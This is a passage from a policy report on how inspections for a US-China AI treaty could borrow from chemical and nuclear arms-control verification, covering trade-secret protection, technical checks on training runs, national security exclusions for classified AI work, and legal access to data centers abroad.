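The declaration and the method of selection will be much harder. A chemical declaration lists substances that an inspector can test for in a sample. An AI declaration might state that a training run used 10^25 FLOP, so the treaty would have to specify how inspectors should calculate that from power readings and job records. It would also need something like the three schedules to separate the most dangerous sites from the rest. Chip counts are the obvious basis, and would be much more reliable than a provider's description of what its chips are for, since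 the provider can switch them from answering customers' questions to training a new model without any change visible from the aisle.

Congress would also have to rewrite the list of excluded data. The 1998 statute protects research data unless the treaty requires access to it, and almost everything in a training log is research data. If Congress copied that exclusion and the AI treaty did not clearly require access to training logs, a developer could lawfully withhold them. The rule on samples would be easier to adapt. Inspectors could take an extract from the job records, with the provider deciding who copied it, and analyze it on a computer that stayed in the United States.

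For a declared site under suspicion, the 2006 statute is the better model. If the data center's power readings were 30 megawatts higher than its declared jobs could explain, an official could swear that the declaration was probably incomplete and that the missing job records were on the site. Under the 1998 rule for challenge inspections, the same official would have to persuade a judge that someone had probably violated the statute, even though the cause might be a faulty meter or a clerical mistake. The 2006 approach carries some legal risk if undeclared training is a crime, because a developer could then cite the Texas magistrate's ruling on immigration raids.

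Officials would still need a criminal search warrant to inspect an undeclared warehouse, as Shiffrin thought in 1996. The provider would have filed no declaration that officials could call incomplete, and its owner would have had no notice that inspectors might come. High electricity use alone would probably not persuade a judge, because ordinary cloud businesses also use a lot of power. Officials would need evidence of a forbidden training run, such as an engineer's testimony or a record of chips bought under a false name.

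## Inspecting chemical plants and protecting company secrets, 1997 to 2026

The OPCW began inspecting chemical plants in 1997. By August 2015 it had made 3,000 industry inspections, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015), and more than 80 states had plants open to inspection. Until the pandemic, it usually made 241 inspections a year. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 39 states in 2025, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

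### A day at the plant

Most visits are short. The table below compares the 2025 figures with the notice periods and time limits in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

| Type of plant | Notice of a routine visit | Time limit | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (weapons agents and their closest ingredients) | 24 hours | Set separately for each site | 11 |
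| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Plants making other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

In 2025, 70% of inspections were limited to one day, and the companies had five days to prepare. Five days' notice does little harm at a chemical plant, because a company cannot easily rebuild its pipework in that time and traces of a forbidden chemical may linger in the drains. But a company could finish an AI training run in five days or move it to another data center, so inspectors under an AI treaty would have to give only hours of notice.

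The number of inspections varies widely between countries. NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, had counted 393 industry inspections there by November 2024, after one in 1997. An Indian company that refuses, delays or obstructs an inspection commits an offence, whereas an American company may refuse until a judge issues a warrant. No American court appears to have published a decision about a chemical company that refused. This is consistent with the Justice Department's 1996 prediction that most companies would consent, but a refusal that was settled privately would not appear in the law reports.

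### Challenge inspections and undeclared sites

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect. OTA expected them to be rare at declared plants, because routine visits would settle most doubts and no government would want to "waste" a challenge there. But governments have avoided them even when they had serious suspicions. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons, but Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical assistance rather than a challenge inspection. Inspectors on three visits confirmed that CS, a riot control agent that the treaty bans in warfare, was present on the battlefield. Member states have so far only held talks about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

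The OPCW's staff cannot fill this gap. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) stresses that they cannot open an investigation without a request from a member state. An AI inspectorate with the same limitation could see that a data center's power readings made no sense and still have to wait for a government to make a formal accusation. It would be better to let the inspectorate order an investigation on its own authority.

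The OPCW's record at declared plants is also little evidence of what inspectors miss elsewhere. In Syria, the Assad government misled them for years about the size of its chemical weapons program. After it fell, Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW in August 2025 about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait until the area was safe, and when they arrived on January 27, 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on December 24 and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

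Inspections also depend on governments paying for them. In November 2026 the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share by October, that the OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve, and that operations would pause in December. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Dallafior warned that planned operations would stop from January 1 unless the arrears arrived very soon.

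This would be a greater danger for an AI treaty. The United States and China would probably pay for most of the inspectorate and would host most of the data centers it inspected, so either could halt inspections of its own companies by withholding money. The treaty could guard against this by requiring members to pay several years in advance.

### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War, and the industry later lobbied successfully against ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The Senate did not approve the protocol until the 1970s. By then, companies had learned from public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam that military work could damage their reputations.

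In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90% of US production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. OTA explains that the companies no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted to influence the treaty early rather than have an unsatisfactory one imposed on them, and opposing a ban on poison gas would have looked very bad.

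Industry experts then helped write the inspection rules. In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections, with every plant capable of making chemical weapons open to random visits. The draft treaty focused on dual-use chemicals, which came mainly from plants in the West, so inspecting more plants would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. The US government initially favored the proposal but then narrowed it to keep routine inspectors out of sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also wanted to spare their young chemical industries from inspection.

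AI developers share only some of these motives. A chemical company could support a ban on nerve gas and keep selling paint, but a frontier developer would be accepting limits on its main product. The argument about competitors applies at least as strongly to AI. American developers would have more reason to admit inspectors if their Chinese rivals had to do the same.

The chemical companies worried most about losing trade secrets. Inspection teams are multinational and may include people from rival economies, and a plant cannot choose who comes. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought companies could manage this risk by preparing, and noted that industrial spies already had many other ways to steal a process. It concluded that inspections might "only marginally increase the threat".

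### Why inspections of drug companies failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating an additional protocol that would require states to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to some of them. In July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would not catch countries that cheated. The negotiations collapsed within weeks.

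American drug companies had lobbied hard against routine visits. They had more to lose than chemical companies because some of their secrets are living organisms. A company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and an inspector who left with a few cells on a swab could give a competitor the means to grow it. Commercial secrecy contributed to the protocol's failure, as did the US government's wish to protect its own biodefense work. Without the companies' support, the draft had few defenders in Washington.

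AI resembles the drug industry more than the chemical industry in what a thief can take. A thief at a chemical plant may learn only a temperature or the name of a catalyst, and would still need the rest of the recipe, a plant and people who know how to run it. Model weights can be copied whole, as can a microbe used to make a drug. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could run the model on rented chips the same day.

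### How the chemical treaty protects secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex allows the OPCW to ask only for the information it needs to check compliance, and only staff who need a confidential document for their work may see it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only for one plant can stay locked up there. If a staff member leaks a secret, the Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, but the OPCW is not liable for the leak.

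A Confidentiality Commission can hear disputes between the OPCW and a member state about leaks. In a speech to the commission, *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the OPCW's deputy head called the confidentiality policy essential because the inspections are so intrusive. Member states also review how staff handle confidential information, and did so for 2024, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

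During the visit, companies rely mainly on *managed access*, which means negotiated limits on what inspectors see that still let them check compliance. A plant might cover a secret piece of equipment, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. For challenge inspections, the treaty's list of such measures includes testing samples only for the presence of banned chemicals and logging off computer systems. Logging off is reasonable at a chemical plant, but it would defeat the purpose of most AI inspections.

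A *facility agreement*, which sets out in advance how inspectors will examine a particular site, can include many of these limits. The treaty requires one for Schedule 1 plants and normally for Schedule 2 plants, and makes it optional for the rest. In the United States, the agreement can replace the statute's standard inspection procedures and narrow or widen what inspectors may examine. OTA recommended that the government help companies identify their secrets and run mock inspections before real ones.

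Besides banning the sending of samples abroad, American law makes it a crime for officials to willfully disclose confidential business information. Under the U.S. Code, the President can also reject an inspector whose presence would endanger the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review that decision.

The industry also wanted compensation for secrets lost through an inspector's misconduct. OTA noted that the government would have to accept this liability voluntarily. Congress did so in the 1998 statute by giving up the government's immunity from such lawsuits. The companies had hoped for a simple administrative process, but a company with a claim must prove its loss in federal court.

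### Weights, code and customer lists

A frontier developer's secrets include its model weights, its training code and methods, and its customers' names. The protections for chemical plants' secrets would work quite differently for each.

| Protection | Model weights | Training code | Customer lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking only for necessary information | Strong, because few checks require a copy | Partial, because inspectors must read some of it | Strong, because job sizes usually matter more than names |
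| Managed access | Strong if inspectors can test the model without seeing the file | Weak, because a skilled reader remembers a good idea | Strong, because the company can replace names with numbers |
| Facility agreement | Can specify the machine that the file never leaves | Can specify who reads which parts, and in which room | Can specify when inspectors may learn a name |
| No samples abroad | Weak without network controls, because a copy can cross a border in minutes | Weak, because the reader goes home | Moderate |
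| Penalties for leaks | Too late to help | Moderate, but a leaked idea is hard to trace | Moderate |
| Government liability | Pays the company but leaves the model in the thief's hands | Pays if the company can prove its loss | Covers most of the harm |

The chemical inspection rules would protect customer lists, an ordinary trade secret, reasonably well. Training code is harder to protect because much of its value may lie in a single technique that an expert could understand in an afternoon and use at another company years later. The Confidentiality Annex's secrecy agreements would help, but an AI treaty should probably also bar inspectors from joining a competing developer for some time after they leave the inspectorate.

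Penalties and compensation are close to useless as remedies for stolen model weights. Stealing a chemical process mainly hurts the company that owned it, but stealing a model that governments had agreed to restrict as dangerous could hurt a great many people who would have no claim against anyone. No court order could recall the copies.

An international inspectorate is also a tempting target for attackers. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's network from a car parked at the hotel next door. OPCW reports that between October 2025 and March 2026 it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign of a kind that could have exposed confidential information. In December 2021 a violent group got into its headquarters. Builders will start on the remaining security improvements, including the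 main gates and perimeter fence, at the end of 2026, five years after the break-in.

Storing the world's most capable models in such a building would be reckless. The draft superintelligence treaty would let its technical body demand copies of models in training, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* itself lists leaks of sensitive information among the risks of verification. Negotiators should drop the provision on copies or require the copies to stay on the developer's premises.

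### Checking a model without taking it

The simplest alternative is for inspectors to work on the company's own machines. American courts already use this method in patent lawsuits. The company puts its source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a room where the other side's experts can read it but print only a few pages. Inspectors could read training code and logs the same way, or put test questions to a model.

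This needs no new technology, and a treaty could rely on it immediately. But the company controls the computer and might show inspectors something other than what it uses. British experts who reviewed the Chinese company Huawei's telecoms software ran into this problem. In 2018 their oversight board reported that it could not be sure the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

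**Hash comparison** can partly solve this problem. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Nobody can reconstruct a model's weights from the hash, and changing even one of a trillion weights changes the hash completely. A developer could give inspectors a model's hash when the model passes a safety test. Months later, the inspectors could watch the developer compute the hash of the model on its servers and check whether the two match.

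The mathematics of hashing is decades old and very reliable. But a matching hash shows only that two files are identical, not how the developer trained the model or what the model can do. Even an honest company's hash will change after every small update. Inspectors also have to confirm that the file they hash is the one the company uses to answer customers' questions, which is harder.

A **secure enclave** is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running. An inspector's test program could run in the enclave with the developer's model and output only the result, so the inspector would not see the weights and the developer would not see the test questions. In principle, this is like testing a chemical sample only for the presence of a banned substance.

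Cloud providers already sell enclaves under the name of confidential computing, but the technology was not designed to satisfy suspicious governments. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on protected processors made by Intel and AMD. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the keys that sign the processors' statements about what they are running. They showed that an attacker could use such keys to make unprotected work on Nvidia's AI chips look protected. A developer under inspection has physical access to its own servers, so enclaves are useful against a curious employee or an ordinary hacker but not yet reliable against a state that wants to cheat.

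Inspectors could also check a declared training run by re-running part of it. During training, the developer would regularly save the model's weights and give inspectors the hash of each saved copy. Inspectors would later choose random segments of the run, repeat each one from the weights saved at its start using the declared code and data, and check that the result was close to the weights saved at its end.

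Suppose the developer has divided a run into 1,000 segments and falsified 10 of them to hide forbidden work. Inspectors who re-run 50 segments have about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. If the developer has falsified 100 segments, their chance is above 99%. The method is therefore good at exposing extensive falsification, but much less so when only a few segments are false.

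Repeating part of a training run to check it is also slow. Five percent of a 10^25 FLOP run would keep 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for about two weeks, far longer than the chemical treaty allows for a routine visit. Because of small rounding differences, an honest re-run may not match exactly, so inspectors must tolerate some error without leaving room for fraud. They also need the actual weights and training data, so the chips they use must be secure. Both governments would have to trust those chips, which could perhaps be achieved by buying them at random from ordinary stock and keeping them in a sealed room at the developer's site. Researchers have tested parts of this method on small models, but nobody has used it to check a frontier developer against its will.

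Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies for confidential verification had yet to be built or stress-tested. The superintelligence draft similarly assumes that engineers still need to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips. Until they do, its inspectors would rely on continuing physical access to the chips.

All four methods examine only the models and training runs that the developer has shown to the inspectors, so none can rule out a second set of chips in another building. To find such chips, inspectors need chip counts, power readings and sales records, which reveal far less about how a model works. A treaty could therefore begin with these records and with review on the company's own machines, then add enclaves and re-running once outside experts had tried and failed to cheat them.

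## National security exclusions and firms doing classified work, 1998 to 2026

A data center may hold military as well as commercial secrets, and a government may want to keep foreign inspectors away from them altogether. A *national security exclusion* is a state's reserved right to do this. The United States has one in its law on chemical inspections and another in its nuclear inspection agreement. Critics said the chemical exclusion violated the chemical weapons treaty. Other governments accepted the nuclear exclusion in advance.

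### The President's power to refuse

Under the 1998 chemical weapons statute, officials can ask a judge for a warrant if a plant's owner refuses inspectors, but a refusal by the President stops the inspection. The U.S. Code allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the country on determining that the visit "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The refusal must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the President does not have to explain it or offer inspectors an alternative.

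The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Article IX says each member "shall permit" one. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection. To do so, three-quarters of its 41 members must vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accusing state nor the accused may take part in the decision.

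While the bill was before Congress, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that the President's power "directly contradicts" this obligation. She predicted that other countries would adopt the same power and refuse inspections requested by the United States. The treaty's supporters hoped to change the clause when the House and Senate reconciled their bills. According to Bowman's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002), they never got the chance because Congress put the text unchanged into a large spending law.

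The critics were right that a refusal would break the treaty. An American court would apply the statute because it is newer than the treaty, but a country cannot excuse a breach of international law by citing its own laws. Countries have not used challenge inspections, so no President has had one to refuse, and the critics' prediction is harder to assess.

Managed access already gave the United States a less drastic way to protect military secrets. The treaty's annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* (Federation of American Scientists), requires a state that uses managed access to try to show that what it hid is unrelated to the suspicion, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look from the doorway. An AI treaty should impose this duty whenever a state cites national security. Without it, a rival cannot tell whether a closed hall contains a military logistics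 system or a forbidden training run.

### Why other states accepted the nuclear exclusion

Article 1.b of the US Additional Protocol, signed with the IAEA in June 1998, lets the United States exclude from the protocol any activity of "direct national security significance", along with related places and information. Secretary of State Colin Powell explained in his report to the President, in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), that the United States has "sole discretion" to decide what qualifies. Article 1.c separately allows it to use managed access to protect such activities, a right that states without nuclear weapons do not have. The rest of the text is nearly identical to the model that those states sign, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, *Additional Protocol*.

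Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, told senators in January 2004 that the national security exclusion let the United States deny access "anytime, anyplace", the Arms Control Association reported. In 2006 Congress required officials to deny access to some sites. Under the U.S. Code, they may not declare Defense or Energy Department sites of direct national security significance to the IAEA or open them to its inspectors.

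Other states accepted such a broad exclusion because they were not relying on the inspections to restrain the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not require nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors, and other governments already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. Countries such as Germany and Japan instead feared that inspections would cost their nuclear companies money and expose their trade secrets while American competitors escaped them. President Lyndon Johnson promised in 1967 to open American plants to inspection too, except those excluded for national security, and Powell called that offer critical to winning those countries over.

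The same argument came up again in the 1990s, after the Gulf War revealed the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear program. The United States wanted the IAEA to have stronger powers. Many states without nuclear weapons urged the United States to accept those powers too, and it agreed, subject to the national security exclusion. By the end of March 2002, 61 states had signed additional protocols granting these powers.

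The main purpose of an AI treaty between the United States and China would be to restrain the two leading AI powers. It would fail to do so if either could exclude a large training run. The nuclear exclusion is therefore a poor precedent for how much a state may hide, although its screening procedure is still useful.

### Screening sites before declaration

Civilian agencies collect reports on nuclear work from companies and laboratories, and American officials decide what to exclude before the IAEA sees the list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security planned an electronic tool for agencies to flag sensitive entries. A defense contractor that has to report its work notifies its Pentagon program manager, who either assesses how inspectors could visit safely or justifies an exclusion in writing.

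Under *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019), a treaty manager sends the reports to the armed services and other parts of the Department of Defense, which have 60 days to identify what must stay off the list. If they lack the information to decide, they exclude the site until they have it. If officials disagree during an inspection and can't settle the matter within the treaty's deadline, they also exclude first and resolve the dispute later. The department can withdraw a site it has already declared if circumstances change.

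The instruction covers any space the department owns, leases, funds or uses for national security, or did so in the past. It can also cover a neighboring site if a visit there could expose the department's work.

These rules suit nuclear inspections, where other states lose little if the United States excludes too much. Under an AI treaty, a missing form should not be enough to keep a data center undeclared. Officials could have 60 days to review each site, but if they had not justified an exclusion by then, the government should have to declare the site.

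### Which AI companies do classified work

Most leading American frontier developers and cloud providers have worked for the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks. A Pentagon official said some of the companies had active contracts and others had yet to sign one (Los Angeles Times, *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026).

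| Company | Defense work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 award; classified-network agreement; ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform |
| Google | July 2025 award; classified-network agreement; Gemini on GenAI.mil |
| SpaceX and xAI | July 2025 award to xAI; classified-network agreement with SpaceX; Grok on GenAI.mil |
| Anthropic | July 2025 award; earlier classified use of Claude; no agreement in May 2026 |
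| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Classified-network agreements; secure cloud services |
| Nvidia | Classified-network agreement for its Nemotron models |
| Reflection AI | Classified-network agreement, though it had not yet released a model |

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil in August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports a close relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had already won places on a CIA cloud contract in 2020 and on a Pentagon one worth up to $9 billion in 2022.

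After Anthropic objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and Anthropic sued. By September, the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### How companies separate classified work

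A company and its employees need government clearances before they can do classified work. Employees handle the most sensitive intelligence in accredited rooms that are built to prevent eavesdropping and where personal phones are forbidden. Cloud providers run classified computing in isolated regions, which are data centers with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet.

The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The May 2026 agreements cover its impact level 6 and 7 networks, according to the Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* describes these as secret and top-secret environments. Newer AI suppliers said the military now brings them onto such networks in less than three months, down from 18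 months or more. If a treaty relied on yearly declarations, much of the excluded computing could therefore have been added since the last declaration.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing environments in which the models run, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. A developer can train a model in an ordinary commercial data center and then copy it into an isolated region. The physical separation protects the military's use of the model, but the original weights stay on commercial systems.

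### When one model serves both customers

Suppose a cloud provider has 40,000 H100 chips in one building. A developer trains its models on 36,000 of them and sells access to the public. The other 4,000 are in a locked hall, where the Pentagon runs a version of the same model that it paid the developer to adapt. (These figures are invented.)

If an AI treaty copied the Pentagon's nuclear definition, the locked hall would be excluded because the department uses it. Officials could also exclude the adjacent training hall, where inspectors might learn something about the military version of the model, and the office where engineers adapted it. Because the definition covers past work, some of Anthropic's sites might qualify for exclusion even after the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Nearly every leading American developer could claim an exemption, and a company that couldn't would have a reason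 to seek a small defense contract.

By contrast, a narrow exclusion that covered only the military's files would still let inspectors read the locked hall's power meter and job records. Troops use AI for planning, logistics and targeting, so a rival who saw a sudden rise in activity might infer that an operation was coming. Officials would need to test how much such readings reveal before agreeing to share them. The U.S. Code already requires similar vulnerability assessments for nuclear inspections.

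The government might also object to inspectors testing the commercial model, because any weakness they found could exist in the military version. But a foreign intelligence service can already look for such weaknesses with an ordinary subscription. Officials would have a much better case for refusing to let inspectors copy the weights.

At 40% of their peak speed, the 4,000 H100 chips in the locked hall alone could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft superintelligence treaty would not allow any training run to exceed that amount.

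### The European Union's exclusion

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a narrower test for exclusion than the Pentagon's. It does not apply to AI systems that a company or public body supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It still covers systems with both military and civilian uses. If the police later use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

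This exclusion covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, and does not mention the general-purpose AI models underneath, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A developer that sold one model to a hospital and an army would still have to meet the Act's duties for the model, although the army's own application would be exempt. The position of a model built only for a defense ministry is less clear, and its developer would probably argue that the Act does not apply. The EU treaties also let member states withhold information if they consider that disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

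If an AI treaty's military exclusion used the word "exclusively", as the AI Act's does, a developer could not escape the treaty by taking one defense contract, but a government could still move a forbidden training run into a purely military data center. The AI Act does not address that problem because it was never meant to limit armies.

### Designing an exclusion for AI

Negotiators could define the excluded area in several ways, let a country's own officials inspect it, or limit its size.

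| Option | What inspectors could still check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a site | Chips and electricity going in | The whole site could be used for forbidden training |
| Exclude racks | The rest of the hall, and cables leaving the covered racks | Inspectors work very close to secret equipment |
| Exclude a workload | All other jobs on the same chips | Anyone can label a job classified |
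| Use cleared national inspectors | Their signed findings | A rival may not believe them |
| Cap excluded computing power | The number of chips in excluded areas | Hidden chips would not count toward the cap |

Excluding individual workloads from inspection is the worst choice, because chips can switch from a military job to a forbidden training run in seconds, and inspectors would have to rely on the government to tell them which was running. Excluding racks is better, but much classified computing already takes place in isolated regions, so excluding whole sites would usually be simpler. Inspectors can also watch a site's perimeter. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they may log vehicles leaving the site and work in a band up to 50 meters wide around the perimeter, but they may not inspect vehicles going in. AI inspectors would need the right to inspect incoming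 vehicles, which could carry undeclared chips.

American officials with security clearances could read the job records of an American site and report only whether it had broken the treaty's limits. This would help the US government catch a contractor that was deceiving it, but it would do little to reassure China, since the inspectors would work for the government under suspicion. The US government would have no more trust in Chinese officials inspecting Chinese sites, especially given China's secrecy laws.

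A cap on excluded chips does not depend on that trust as long as inspectors can count the chips, but it is hard to set. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so to rule out a secret run of more than 10^24 FLOP within a year, each country could exclude only about 80 chips. That is far too few for a military whose main AI platform had more than 1.3 million users within five months. If the treaty's limit were 10^26 FLOP, the cap could be about 8,000 chips, which might be workable.

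A treaty with a low training limit would need a further safeguard, such as allowing only slow connections between small groups of excluded chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but it would be much harder to use them together to train a large model. Inspectors could check the cables before the site began classified work, and cleared officials could check them afterwards. This protection would weaken if developers got better at training over slow connections.

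The best arrangement would combine a cap with exclusions for whole sites used only for classified work. Each government would give the inspectorate a confidential list of those sites and their chip counts. Inspectors would check deliveries and read a monthly electricity total, which would reveal much less about military operations than minute-by-minute readings. Governments could not exclude halls used to train commercial models. In the invented example, the provider would have to move the 4,000 military chips to a separate building.

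Congress would also have to leave out the President's power under the 1998 statute to block inspections. An AI statute could let the President delay an inspection for a few days to remove or cover secrets, but not cancel it. If inspectors still could not enter part of a site, the government would have to offer other evidence and count every chip it kept out of view toward the national cap.

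## Computing hosted abroad by multinational cloud providers, 2013 to 2026

American cloud providers run data centers in dozens of countries. A US court can order one of these companies to hand over files stored at almost any of these sites, but it cannot send an inspector into a data center in Dublin or Abu Dhabi.

International law treats making rules and enforcing them as separate powers. A state may regulate some conduct abroad, especially by its own citizens and companies, but its officials may act on another state's territory only with that state's consent. In the classic *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey try a French officer, who had landed in Constantinople, over a collision between a French ship and a Turkish one. But the court also said that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" without permission.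 Switzerland makes it a crime to carry out official acts there for a foreign government without authorization, and a company's consent is no defense.

### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails. They were on a server in Dublin because Microsoft stored messages near the country users named when they signed up.

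The government said it was not searching anything in Ireland. Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, and American courts had long made companies produce documents abroad that they controlled. Microsoft replied that the emails belonged to its customer, and that nothing in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the law behind the warrant, showed that Congress meant it to apply abroad. Ireland told the appeals court that it would quickly consider a request under its legal assistance treaty with the United States.

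The trial court sided with the government in 2014, but the Second Circuit reversed in July 2016. It reasoned that the Act's main purpose was to protect users' privacy, and that any invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the emails. Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but urged Congress to revise the law, because a company could now put emails beyond the reach of a warrant by choosing where to store them.

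The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress changed the law the next month, prosecutors obtained a new warrant, and in April the Court declared the case moot.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers to produce data within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Some courts define control as the legal right to obtain the data, others as the practical ability to obtain it. If an engineer in Seattle can download the job records of a data center in Abu Dhabi, the provider would probably have to produce them under either definition. The Act also covers foreign providers subject to US jurisdiction.

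A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and compliance might break the law of a country that has an executive agreement with the United States. If the country has no such agreement, a court may still weigh the conflict under older case law.

In cases of serious crime, these executive agreements let each country's authorities send orders for data directly to providers in the other. Britain's took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Without such an agreement, the Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving the contents of communications to a foreign government.

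The CLOUD Act gives nobody a right to enter a building. The provider's own staff copy the data, so American officials do not have to go abroad. This is enough when the evidence is a file, such as an email, but it is much less useful for checking chips, because a data center whose inventory lists 10,000 chips could contain 15,000. The Act also leaves open whether a provider must decrypt files, so an order for a developer's encrypted model weights might produce only unreadable data. A demand for the contents of a customer's files usually requires a criminal search warrant, which officials could not get for a routine treaty inspection.

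### Laws that forbid compliance

A company that obeys an American order may break the law where the data is stored. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows European authorities to recognize or enforce a foreign court's or agency's demand for personal data only if the demand rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A company may still transfer the data on another legal ground, but if that ground does not apply, it can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

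Chip counts and power readings are normally non-personal data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU if their access would conflict with EU or national law. France has had a broader ban since 1968 on sending commercial or technical documents abroad for use in foreign proceedings, except under a treaty. China also has a blocking rule.

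American judges have not treated such laws as a complete defense. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the French ban did not stop an American court from ordering a French company to produce documents. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never give French data to US authorities without France's approval. He said the company had not done so.

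The EU has adopted much the same approach as the CLOUD Act. Under its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 18, 2026, an authority in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data for a criminal case, even if the data is stored outside the EU. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. For the contents of files, a judge must issue or approve the order, and the suspected offence must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Providers that disobey risk fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover, but a provider can object to an order on the grounds that complying would break another country's law.

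An AI treaty could remove much of this conflict. Article 48, the Data Act and the French ban all make exceptions for international agreements, so the treaty would only have to state clearly which records companies must produce and who may receive them.

### Inspection as the price of chips

Export controls give the United States a way to obtain physical access abroad. American export law applies to the chips, so it can bind a foreign data center that has no other connection with the United States (Mondaq, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to a license and refuse the next one if the buyer breaks them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows certain chips to go to China only if the recipient has adequate security procedures and a third party has tested the chips in the United States.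 The 2025 deals to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also included security and reporting requirements.

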